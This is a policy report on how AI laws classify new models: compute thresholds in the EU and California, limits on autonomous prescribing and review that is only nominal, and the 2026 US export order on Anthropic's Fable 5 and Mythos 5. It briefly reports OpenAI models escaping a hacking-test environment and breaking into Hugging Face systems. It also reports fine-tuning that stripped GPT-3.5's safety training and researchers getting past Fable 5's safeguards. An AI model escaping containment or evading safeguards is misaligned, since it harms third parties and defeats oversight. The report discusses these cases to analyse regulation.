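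Judge Nanette Laughrey, a federal judge in Missouri, saw no problem with the blank forms, since in 1978 the state's highest court had allowed the sale of do-it-yourself divorce kits. But she thought a jury could find that the second service was the unauthorised practice of law. The customer never saw the blank template or chose which clauses to use, and the process closely resembled a lawyer questioning a client and then drafting a document. The parties settled before trial, so no jury decided the question.

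Laughrey wrote that the service went beyond self-help because of the role of LegalZoom's employees, including those who had written the templates and the rules for choosing between them. She wrote that the internet itself was irrelevant. This reasoning fits software of 2011, but it could give a strange result for a language model, because no employee writes a rule for which clause a widow with two children needs. If human involvement made LegalZoom's service legal practice, a developer might argue that its model falls outside the prohibition because it needs less human help. The service's similarity to a lawyer's interview is a sounder basis for the decision, since it would apply however the software chose the clauses.

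In an earlier case, in 1999, a federal judge in Texas banned the sale of Quicken Family Lawyer, a program on a disc that helped users prepare wills and contracts. The ruling did not depend on anything employees did. The Texas legislature responded within months by exempting such products if they stated clearly and conspicuously that they were not a substitute for a lawyer's advice. The exemption protected buyers' access to cheap documents, but it made a product's legality depend on a notice that did not change what the program did.

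Bradley Heppner, a businessman facing fraud charges in New York, used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to work out possible defences and then sent the results to his lawyers. In February 2026, in *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect the documents from prosecutors, because Claude was not a lawyer and Anthropic's terms gave Heppner no reasonable expectation of confidentiality. Rakoff suggested that privilege might have applied if Heppner's lawyers had directed him to use Claude, because it might then have resembled an expert working for them.

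The ruling showed that users can get something resembling a lawyer's advice without a lawyer's protections, but it did not decide whether a chatbot that gives legal advice breaks the law. The following month, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America raised the licensing question more directly when it sued OpenAI in Chicago, alleging that ChatGPT had practised law without a licence by helping a woman try to reopen a settled disability claim. The complaint concerns what the chatbot did for her, and a court could assess it without identifying a human employee who had drafted anything.

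### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah has tried suspending the licensing rules for one narrow task. In January 2026 the state announced that an AI system made by Doctronic, a health-technology company, could renew some prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. A patient confirms that they are in Utah, and the system finds their existing prescriptions and asks the questions a doctor would ask. If the answers raise no concern, it sends the renewal to a pharmacy. Doctronic charged $4 for the service.

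The legal basis is Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024, which created a state office that can make "regulatory mitigation" agreements. Under such an agreement, the state relaxes particular rules for a company for a limited period, and the company tests its product under agreed conditions and shares what it learns. Utah therefore did not have to decide that software was a doctor or that renewing a prescription was no longer medical practice.

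The agreement covered about 190 common drugs that a clinician had already prescribed. It excluded painkillers with a risk of abuse, drugs for attention deficit disorder, and injections. Doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system could act alone in that class. The system also had to refer uncertain cases to a doctor. Doctronic obtained malpractice insurance covering the system's decisions, so an injured patient would have somebody to claim against.

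Before the launch, Doctronic compared its system with doctors on 500 urgent-care cases and reported that their treatment plans matched in 99.2 per cent of them, or all but four. The result is encouraging but does not measure the safety of renewals, which require the system to detect, for instance, that a patient's kidneys have worsened since the last prescription. The review of 250 renewals is also too small to rule out uncommon errors. If doctors found no serious mistakes in it, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Continued checking after the system starts to act alone is therefore more important than the initial review.

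Federal law also limits what Utah can allow. Pharmacists may dispense prescription drugs only on the order of a practitioner "licensed by law" to administer them. States decide whom to license, but an agreement to relax state rules may not count as a licence. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in January 2025, would let AI qualify as a prescribing practitioner if a state authorised it and the FDA had cleared or approved it. Without such a change, a company in Doctronic's position has to argue that its agreement with the state counts as a licence, and no state office can settle that question.

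### A person who approves everything

Companies can avoid an autonomy rule by keeping a person in place who does very little, which can be dangerous. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at a television programme on her phone. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had earlier cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Uber sold its self-driving business in 2020. In November 2026 it returned to testing in the Bay Area, this time with nobody at the wheel (Maxwell, 2026, *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests In Bay Area*).

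Supervision can become nominal in an office too. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had used a computer system to reject more than 300,000 claims in two months. A doctor had signed every rejection, but the doctors had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, which is too little time to read a medical file.

European data protection law generally restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily, even if the lender formally makes the final choice. Applied to Cigna, the same approach would treat the computer's output as the decision and the doctor's signature as a formality.

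Regulators still need evidence that supervision is nominal, and a high approval rate is not enough. If a system makes one mistake in every 10,000 decisions, a perfectly careful reviewer would have about a 90 per cent chance of correctly approving all of the first thousand. A better test would be to insert known errors and count how many the reviewer catches. A regulator could also check how long reviewers spend on each case, whether they see the underlying information, and whether they can refuse approval without being penalised for slow work.

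Critics object that an autonomy rule rewards companies for keeping a human who adds no safety. Tesla files fewer reports than Waymo because a person sits in the driver's seat, even though people are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely fails. As the software improves, its supervisor gets less practice and is more likely to be looking away when it fails. A company might also delay removing the driver from a car that would be safer without one, to avoid needing another permit.

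The objection is right about reporting. A regulator needs to know how often supervised systems fail because that helps it decide when supervision can end, and Waymo's proposal to the California commission would have provided some of that information. But the objection is weaker against requiring a fresh decision when the driver is removed. Even an inattentive driver is licensed, may prevent some crashes, and can be questioned afterwards. Having to hire a driver for every car also puts a practical limit on how many cars a company can run. A regulator can reasonably ask what will replace these functions, and it may conclude, as Britain's Act allows, that the car is safe enough to drive without anyone watching.

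## How AI laws separate a new model from a new version

California classifies cars partly by whether someone has to watch the road, but both California and the European Union classify general-purpose AI models mainly by training compute. Legislators use compute to decide which models need special rules. Compute also affects whether a developer's latest release counts as a new model, with new duties, or as another version of an old one. That distinction is harder to draw because developers keep training their models after release.

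### The EU's two compute lines

The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Many companies could not be sure whether their model fits that definition, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a simpler test. A model probably counts if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can produce text or speech, or turn a written description into images or video.

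The threshold of 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP) is roughly what a developer needs to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. Training a billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10⁹ × 1.7 × 10¹³, or about 10²³, operations. The Commission allows for exceptions in both directions. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if its developer used 10²⁴ FLOP to train it. An unusually versatile model may be general-purpose even if its training took less than 10²³ FLOP.

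Heavier duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act presumes that such a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and therefore poses a "systemic risk". Its provider, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market, must test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Because developers reserve computing power in advance, the provider may know this before training starts.

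A provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model is not among the most advanced. It has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot argue that safeguards have made a highly capable model safe enough to leave the category. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, so extra safeguards on one would not by themselves put the two in different classes.

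The standard rises over time because each model is compared with the best models of the day. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP might have been exceptional in 2024 and ordinary two years later. The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts this power with American bills, which generally set higher compute thresholds.

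### One model for its original developer

Developers merge the weights of several models, or use a large model to train a smaller one, so it may not be obvious where one model ends and the next begins. The European Commission chose a broad definition, under which a model begins at the start of the large pre-training run and remains the same model whatever its provider does to it afterwards, before or after release.

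A different rule applies to a downstream modifier, a company that alters a model someone else developed. The modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' "indicative criterion" for such a change is further training that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 250 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, that takes 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the one-third threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. If another company adds 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, a fifth of the original amount, it stays below the threshold. If it adds 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 37 per cent, it crosses the threshold and becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk. The original developer could add either amount without creating a new model.

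This exemption does not free the original developer from its duties, which last for the model's whole life. It must keep the documentation current and continue assessing risks after each round of training. Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, signatories also update their safety reports if further training, new tools or more computation at the time of use materially changes what a model can do. The downstream company may have had no duties as a model provider before it changed the model. The one-third rule therefore determines who is responsible for a change and is a poor guide to whether the change produced something new.

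The Commission makes the downstream company responsible because the original developer could not reasonably foresee the effects of so large a modification. It set the threshold as a fraction instead of a fixed number because training on the same data takes more computation in a larger model. Even when a modification exceeds the threshold, the downstream company's documentation, copyright policy and data summary need to cover only its own changes.

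The fraction is very high compared with ordinary practice. In the example, 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP is enough to train the model on another 4 trillion tokens. A company that adapts the model with a billion tokens of its own documents uses about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.005 per cent of the original amount. The European Commission says in its questions and answers that most modifications will fall below the threshold, which it set high so that companies could build on existing models without a heavy burden.

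Some modifications matter even though they use very little computation. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues overcame the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Doing the same to a more dangerous model could change the risk significantly while using far less than a third of the computation that trained the original. The Commission's criterion is only indicative, so it could depart from it, but a company planning a modification would have little warning. Developers who publish a model's weights have to anticipate such tampering before release.

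Several smaller modifications can also add up. Suppose three companies in turn each add 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to the 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP model. Together they have used 90 per cent as much computation as the original developer, but each has used less than a third as much. Because the rule measures each company's contribution separately, it can miss the cumulative change that regulators of power stations and aircraft try to catch by comparing changes with an old baseline.

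If a company does not know how much computation the original model took and cannot estimate it, the guidelines use the relevant EU threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, the limit becomes a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The company that added 6 × 10²⁴ would then be over the limit, although it would have been under it if the developer had told it the true figure. This fallback allows the limit to be applied even when the original figure is secret, but the same training can have different legal results depending on what the modifier knows.

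It can also be unclear who modified a model. Some developers let customers train a model through an API without giving them the weights. The Commission suggests that control over the weights may be important in deciding whether the customer or the original developer modified the model.

The broad definition of a model also affects deadlines. The European Commission says it can fine providers for breaches of the general-purpose rules from 2 August 2026, but that providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. A model first sold in July 2025 and greatly improved in 2026 would seem to keep the later deadline if the provider built the new version on the same pre-training run.

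### Modifications to high-risk systems

The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which companies sell for sensitive uses such as ranking job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. Before selling one, the provider must confirm that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, data and human oversight. The provider must repeat this conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines that as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

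For example, a company might sell a program that ranks job applicants and describe in its first assessment how the program will keep learning from new data and how much its performance may change. Updates within those limits are not substantial modifications, much as an American device maker can follow a change plan that the FDA has accepted. If the company starts selling the same program to help employers decide whom to dismiss, it has changed the intended purpose and needs a new assessment, even if the model's weights have not changed.

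Under Article 25, another company takes on the provider's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. An employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank applicants could therefore become the provider of a high-risk system without training the model, so the one-third rule would not apply to the change.

Under Article 111, the high-risk rules apply to systems put on the market before a cut-off date only if their design changes significantly after that date. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not the design changes. The cut-off was originally 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment adopted in 2026, postponed both the cut-off and the main duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated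 products such as machinery.

When the Commission proposed the amendment, it said that if one unit was lawfully on the market before the cut-off, later units of the same type and model would be exempt from the new requirements, provided the design stayed the same. A company could therefore still sell an unchanged recruitment program in 2030 without meeting those requirements. Buyers would not lose a working product, but the company would have a reason to postpone improvements, including ones that would make the program fairer.

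### California's line at 10²⁶

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The total includes computation the developer uses for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. Reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards good answers, can take a great deal of computation, so developers could easily have avoided the threshold if the law had left it out.

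A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it is a large frontier developer and has more duties, including that it must publish and follow a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report includes the model's intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

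SB 53 leaves "substantially modified" undefined and requires a large developer to explain in its framework how it decides when a version has changed enough to need another report. The developer judges first, as the owner of a nuclear plant does under the American rule, but California supplies no equivalent of that rule's eight criteria. One developer might count any important gain on tests of dangerous abilities as a substantial modification, while another might count only major retraining.

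*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Companies know most about their own models, so the state trusts them to design their safety practices and disclose the evidence, which public bodies can then check. The aim is to collect information about a fast-changing technology before legislators settle on stricter rules. That is a good reason to let companies propose their own tests for substantial modification in the first year, but it becomes a weaker one once the state has enough frameworks to compare and could choose the best test for everyone.

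California and EU law can treat the same training differently. SB 53 refers to the computing power that a person has used or intends to use, so a company that modifies someone else's model probably has to use more than 10²⁶ operations itself for the law to cover it. The table shows how both laws apply to the 3 × 10²⁵ model.

| Later change | EU, original developer | EU, another company | California |
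|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training | Same model | Not a provider | Below the line |
| 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training | Same model | Becomes a provider | Below the line |
| 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training | Same model | Becomes a provider | Frontier model if the original developer did the training, since the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Ten times more computation per answer | Same model | Not a provider | Below the line |

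In the third row, EU law treats the original developer's system as one model throughout, but California's SB 53 starts to apply to that model partway through its life. A later version can therefore be the first that needs a report under SB 53, even though the developer never started a new pre-training run.

### New York and the federal government

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on training compute, and it prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops the prohibition and largely follows California's law, including its thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and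 $500 million in revenue. It requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days.

Illinois has also passed a law of this kind. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all three states have built their rules around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None requires a developer to obtain a licence for a more capable model. A new model triggers a duty to publish, so if a company misclassifies it as an old version, the public loses information, but the company cannot sell anything otherwise forbidden.

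CSIS traces the 10²⁶ threshold in American bills to President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if they used mainly biological sequence data. The lower figure reflected a worry that a fairly small model could help someone design a pathogen. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A federal export rule published that month also used 10²⁶, but the Commerce Department announced in May that it would rescind the rule. By then, states had taken up the 10²⁶ figure, which no federal programme used any longer. Ziosi wrote in November 2026 that the federal government was still grappling with similar questions.

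### Stronger models below the line

In March 2025 most people expected leading models to pass 10²⁶ training operations soon. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, relayed Anthropic's statement that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was below that level but that future models would be much bigger. California's legislators approved SB 53 six months later.

Training compute then grew less than they had reason to expect. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and some considerably less (reported by the Chinese news site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). backslashN noted on the forum LessWrong that these figures include post-training (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). One reply pointed out that Anthropic's largest models,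 Fable and Mythos, could have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

Most of these models therefore fall outside California's definition, and SB 53 did not require Anthropic to publish a report on them. They could still exceed the EU's threshold, which is ten times lower. If Anthropic has trained even one model above 10²⁶, it is a frontier developer and needs a framework, but it must report only on releases of frontier models. Anthropic publishes detailed documents about its models anyway, but another company with an equally efficient model could publish nothing without violating SB 53.

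Better algorithms explain much of the gap. A developer may choose training data more carefully, design the network to use less computation per token, or help the model learn more from each example. If such methods triple efficiency, a model that would have taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train takes 10²⁶, and a second tripling reduces that to about 3.3 × 10²⁵. All three versions have the same abilities, but only the first exceeds California's threshold.

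Gains from pretraining have also sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of the company's own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. We cannot tell from the curve alone how much of this came from larger training runs and how much from better methods.

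Reinforcement learning can raise capability without changing that loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that the measure describes a model before this second stage of training. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on the paper, gives several of its figures. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of general capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 also had nearly the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149.

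These results show how broad the EU's definition of a model is. The near-identical loss of o1 and GPT-4o suggests, but does not prove, that they came from the same pre-training run. If so, the Commission's guidelines would treat them as one model, even though people widely regarded o1 as a new kind of system. A system's name is also an unreliable guide to whether it counts as a new model. Anthropic, for example, sold the model informally known as Claude 3.6 Sonnet as an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

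In July 2026, during an internal test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped the test environment and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. OpenAI did disclose it to the EU's AI Office. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, considers the incident reportable under EU law but warns that future incidents may not be.

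McCandlish blamed the 10²⁶ threshold for California's omission, according to IT之家. But lowering it might not have been enough, because most of the incidents that SB 53 makes reportable involve death, injury or a catastrophe, which the Act defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Another category covers models that deceive their developer, but it has its own conditions. A break-in that hurts nobody could fall outside all of these categories however much computation the model took, so California would also have to change its definition of an incident.

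### Computation at the time of use

A model like o1 does better when it has longer to reason. A developer can also run a finished model many times and choose the best result. If a model solves a problem on 10 per cent of attempts, and a program can recognise a correct solution, 20 independent attempts will produce at least one correct solution about 88 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰).

OpenAI's own results from 2024 show the effect on the AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. GPT-4o solved 12 per cent of the problems on average, and o1 solved 74 per cent with one attempt at each. With no further training, o1 reached 83 per cent when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93 per cent when a scoring program chose among 1,000 attempts.

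Training compute doesn't account for changes made without further training. A company could raise the limit on how long its model may reason from one minute to several hours without approaching California's threshold or using any of the EU's one-third allowance. In California, whether this counts as substantially modifying the model would depend on the test in the company's framework. The EU handles such changes better because a provider of a model with systemic risk has to keep assessing the risks whether or not the model counts as new.

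The omission matters more for rare and valuable tasks than for ordinary use. An ordinary customer may not want to pay for 1,000 attempts at every question, but an attacker looking for a flaw in a bank's software needs only one success. A model that seems safe in a cheap test may therefore be dangerous when someone spends more on running it.

### Why legislators still count operations

The 2025 paper *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* gives the usual defence of compute thresholds. It quotes earlier research by Heim and Koessler, who argue that compute is correlated with capability and risk, that developers can measure it early, and that outsiders can verify it. Thresholds also exempt small companies that could never afford a large training run.

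The best of these arguments is that training can be measured early. A developer that has reserved chips for a large run can estimate the number of operations before starting, when there is no model to test yet, and EU officials can then prepare for the model. This advantage mostly disappears for a later version, because the model already exists and testing what it does gives stronger evidence than the amount of extra training.

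Training compute is hard to verify from outside a company. According to IT之家, AI companies usually keep the figure secret for competitive reasons, and outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's. A regulator with access to a company's records could check its figure, but the public could not. The EU requires providers to report an estimate to two significant figures and explain how they reached it, which at least gives officials something to examine.

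Over several years, developers have generally needed more computation to make better models, but computation has become a weaker guide to how capable an individual model is. The legal line has to sort models released within months of each other, and among these a difference in method can outweigh a difference in size, as it clearly did with GPT-4.5 and o3.

Lowering the compute threshold would help for a while. Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes it trains models more efficiently. Keeping the revenue test would limit the burden on small companies. But if efficiency tripled every year, a tenfold reduction would offset only about two years of progress, and legislators would have to lower the threshold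 again.

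## Whether an agency can extend old powers to a more capable model

California, New York and Illinois mostly require developers of frontier models to publish information. In June 2026 the federal Commerce Department went further, telling Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its two newest models. Congress had never passed a statute on licensing AI models, so the department relied on its powers over exports.

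Whether those powers extend that far depends on the wording of the export statute and on how American courts treat an agency that finds a new use for old powers. English judges restrain themselves by refusing to fill gaps in an Act, while American judges also restrain the agency by interpreting its statute themselves and requiring it to show clear authority when it claims very large powers.

### Who decides what a statute means

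From 1984 to 2024, federal judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even if they would have read it differently. This rule, known as Chevron after the case that established it, helped the OCC win its dispute over annuities.

The Supreme Court abandoned the rule in Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo (2024). A federal fisheries agency had made owners of herring boats pay up to about $710 a day for the observers their boats had to carry, although the statute did not mention such payments for that kind of boat. Lower courts had deferred to the agency. Six justices held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means and adopt the best reading, not merely a permissible one.

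Congress can still give an agency discretion by using words such as "appropriate", and a court will then check only that the agency stays within that discretion. Judges may also respect an agency's reading of a statute, particularly if the agency adopted it when the statute was new and has held it since. An agency that claims power over a new technology often has no such reading, and sometimes it has spent years saying that it lacked the power.

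### New technology and new claims of power

In 1996 the FDA claimed the power to regulate cigarettes. Its statute defined a drug to include any product, other than food, intended to affect the body's structure or functions, and nicotine affects the body. In FDA v. Brown & Williamson (2000), the Supreme Court ruled against the agency by five votes to four. The FDA considered cigarettes dangerous, and the majority thought the statute would therefore require the agency to ban them. But Congress had passed six laws on tobacco since 1965 on the assumption that cigarettes would stay on sale, and the FDA had told Congress for decades that the agency had no power over them. The majority did not believe that Congress had delegated a decision of such "economic and political significance" in "so cryptic a fashion".

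That reasoning grew into the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authority from Congress to claim power over a matter of great economic or political significance. West Virginia v. EPA (2022) was the first case in which a majority of the Court used the name. A 1970 provision let the EPA limit pollution from existing power stations according to the "best system of emission reduction", which the agency had generally taken to mean ways of making a plant run more cleanly. In 2015, however, it set limits that assumed the industry would move generation from coal to gas, wind and solar. Six justices held that the EPA lacked the "clear congressional authorization" it needed to decide how the country generates its electricity. They noted that Congress had repeatedly declined to pass similar schemes. Justice Kagan replied in dissent that Congress uses broad words so that agencies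 can respond to problems it cannot foresee. English judges give much the same reason for the always-speaking principle.

In Learning Resources v. Trump, decided in February 2026, six justices held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) gives the president no power to impose tariffs. The 1977 statute lets a president "regulate" imports during an emergency, and President Trump had used it to tax goods from almost every country. Only three of the six relied on the major questions doctrine, and they rejected the argument that the doctrine does not apply to foreign affairs. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. The dissenters would not have applied the doctrine to foreign affairs.

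The doctrine applied to cigarettes, power stations and tariffs, though none of them were new, because the government claimed a new power over them. Two rulings from the same day in January 2022 show the difference, since both concerned the new Covid-19 vaccines but only one involved a new power. The Court blocked a rule that would have made about 84 million employees get vaccinated or take weekly tests, because the workplace safety agency had never before regulated a risk that people face just as much outside work. It allowed a similar rule for staff at hospitals and nursing homes that take federal money, because the health department had long required such places to control infection.

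A model's greater capability therefore does not by itself raise a major question. Commerce has licensed software exports for decades, and it could add a new type of software to its list without claiming a new kind of power. It did roughly that with the weights of large models in January 2025, in a rule it later said it would rescind. Deciding who may send questions to a program that never leaves the United States is a different kind of power, no matter how old the program is.

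### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter on 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards.

Bloomberg obtained a copy of the letter, and News Times published its report as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Until further notice, Anthropic had to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any country, or to any "foreign person" wherever that person was. Under the export rules, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident of the United States, or any foreign company. The restriction therefore covered some of Anthropic's own researchers. Lutnick threatened criminal and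 civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

Americans could lawfully have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled the models for everyone that evening. Its older models stayed available, as the company explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick eased the order in a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter allowed a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed under the original order until 30 June, when Commerce lifted the controls on both models. The public regained access to Fable 5 the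 next day.

The order treated the two models as different in kind from the older Claude Opus 4.8, which foreigners could still use. The published wording names the two products but sets no threshold of capability or training compute that would explain the difference. Four members of Congress, two from each party, raised this with Lutnick on 18 June. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, they asked whether other companies' models had the same worrying capability and whether the department had judged them all by the same standard.

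The second letter also freed Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, before Fable 5. That order is odd if the decision depended on what each model would do, but it makes sense if Commerce mainly wanted to control who had access. Mythos 5 went to organisations that officials had approved, while Fable 5 was for anybody.

### The two powers that Commerce cited

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations. Normally a company checks a public list to see whether it needs a licence to send its product to a particular country. BIS can also privately notify a single company, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence. The letter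 takes effect immediately, without public consultation.

Commerce has fairly regularly sent such letters to makers of chips and chip-making equipment to stop sales to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. No earlier letter had covered every foreign person in the world.

Lutnick's letter cited 15 CFR 744.22, a regulation on military intelligence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that BIS may use it to require a licence for specific exports if there is an unacceptable risk that somebody will divert the item to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. An order that stops a Canadian accountant from using a chatbot looks much wider than that. Commerce could answer that the regulation is about diversion,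 and that a Russian intelligence officer can easily open an account in Toronto. Lutnick's second letter did refer to "diversion risks". But almost anything that foreigners can buy over the internet could reach Russia in the same way, so if that possibility were enough, the regulation's list of countries would not limit anything.

The letter also cited a section of the Act itself, 50 USC 4817(b)(1), which provides for controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. This section gives Commerce better support because Congress wrote it for technologies that were not yet on any list and expressly allowed interim controls such as a notice informing a person that a licence is required.

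The procedural difficulty is that the section applies to technology that the government has identified through a process involving several departments and a period for public comment. The four members of Congress asked whether Commerce had followed this process and, if not, why it thought it could skip it. A frontier model is a clear example of an emerging technology, but Congress also required the government to identify it as one. The word "interim" may help Commerce a little, since a temporary control would be of limited use if officials had to finish a consultation before imposing it.

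### Is answering a question an export?

Both powers concern exports, so Commerce can use neither unless Anthropic was exporting something. Sending an item out of the country is an export. So is releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which the regulations treat as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export." For example, if a company shows an Indian engineer in Ohio the controlled design for a machine tool, it has exported the design to India.

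When somebody in India sends a question to Fable 5, the model's weights stay on a server and only text crosses the border. The Commerce Department had never before treated this as an export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) distinguishes three things that export controls on a hosted model might cover: the weights, the answers and access to the running model.

The weights are the easiest to control because they are the technology itself. An engineer who can read them has received the technology, much as the engineer in Ohio did. But ordinary customers never receive the weights, so a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that such a control might shut out some of the people needed to fix the security problem that worried the government.

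A control on answers would affect customers. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use controlled items, and a conversation can release that information. If Mythos 5 gave a foreign user working instructions for a controlled hacking tool, Anthropic might well have exported those instructions. Rozenshtein thinks the definition arguably covers some of what the models produce. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that the letter restricted the models rather than particular answers, and never identified the controlled items the answers would help anyone make.

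The Ohio company may let the Indian engineer talk to colleagues who know the controlled design, as long as they do not disclose it. On the same reasoning, Commerce could bar Anthropic from giving foreigners certain answers, but not from letting them ask questions. A ban on all access would need further justification, such as evidence that the safeguards could not block the dangerous answers. Rozenshtein notes that the government and Anthropic disagreed about whether the safeguards could do so.

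### The case against treating access as an export

Commerce's past statements are the main obstacle. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that companies throughout the industry have relied on these opinions and that they were still on the BIS website in June. After Loper Bright, a court would not have to accept the department's new reading and could treat the earlier opinions as evidence against it.

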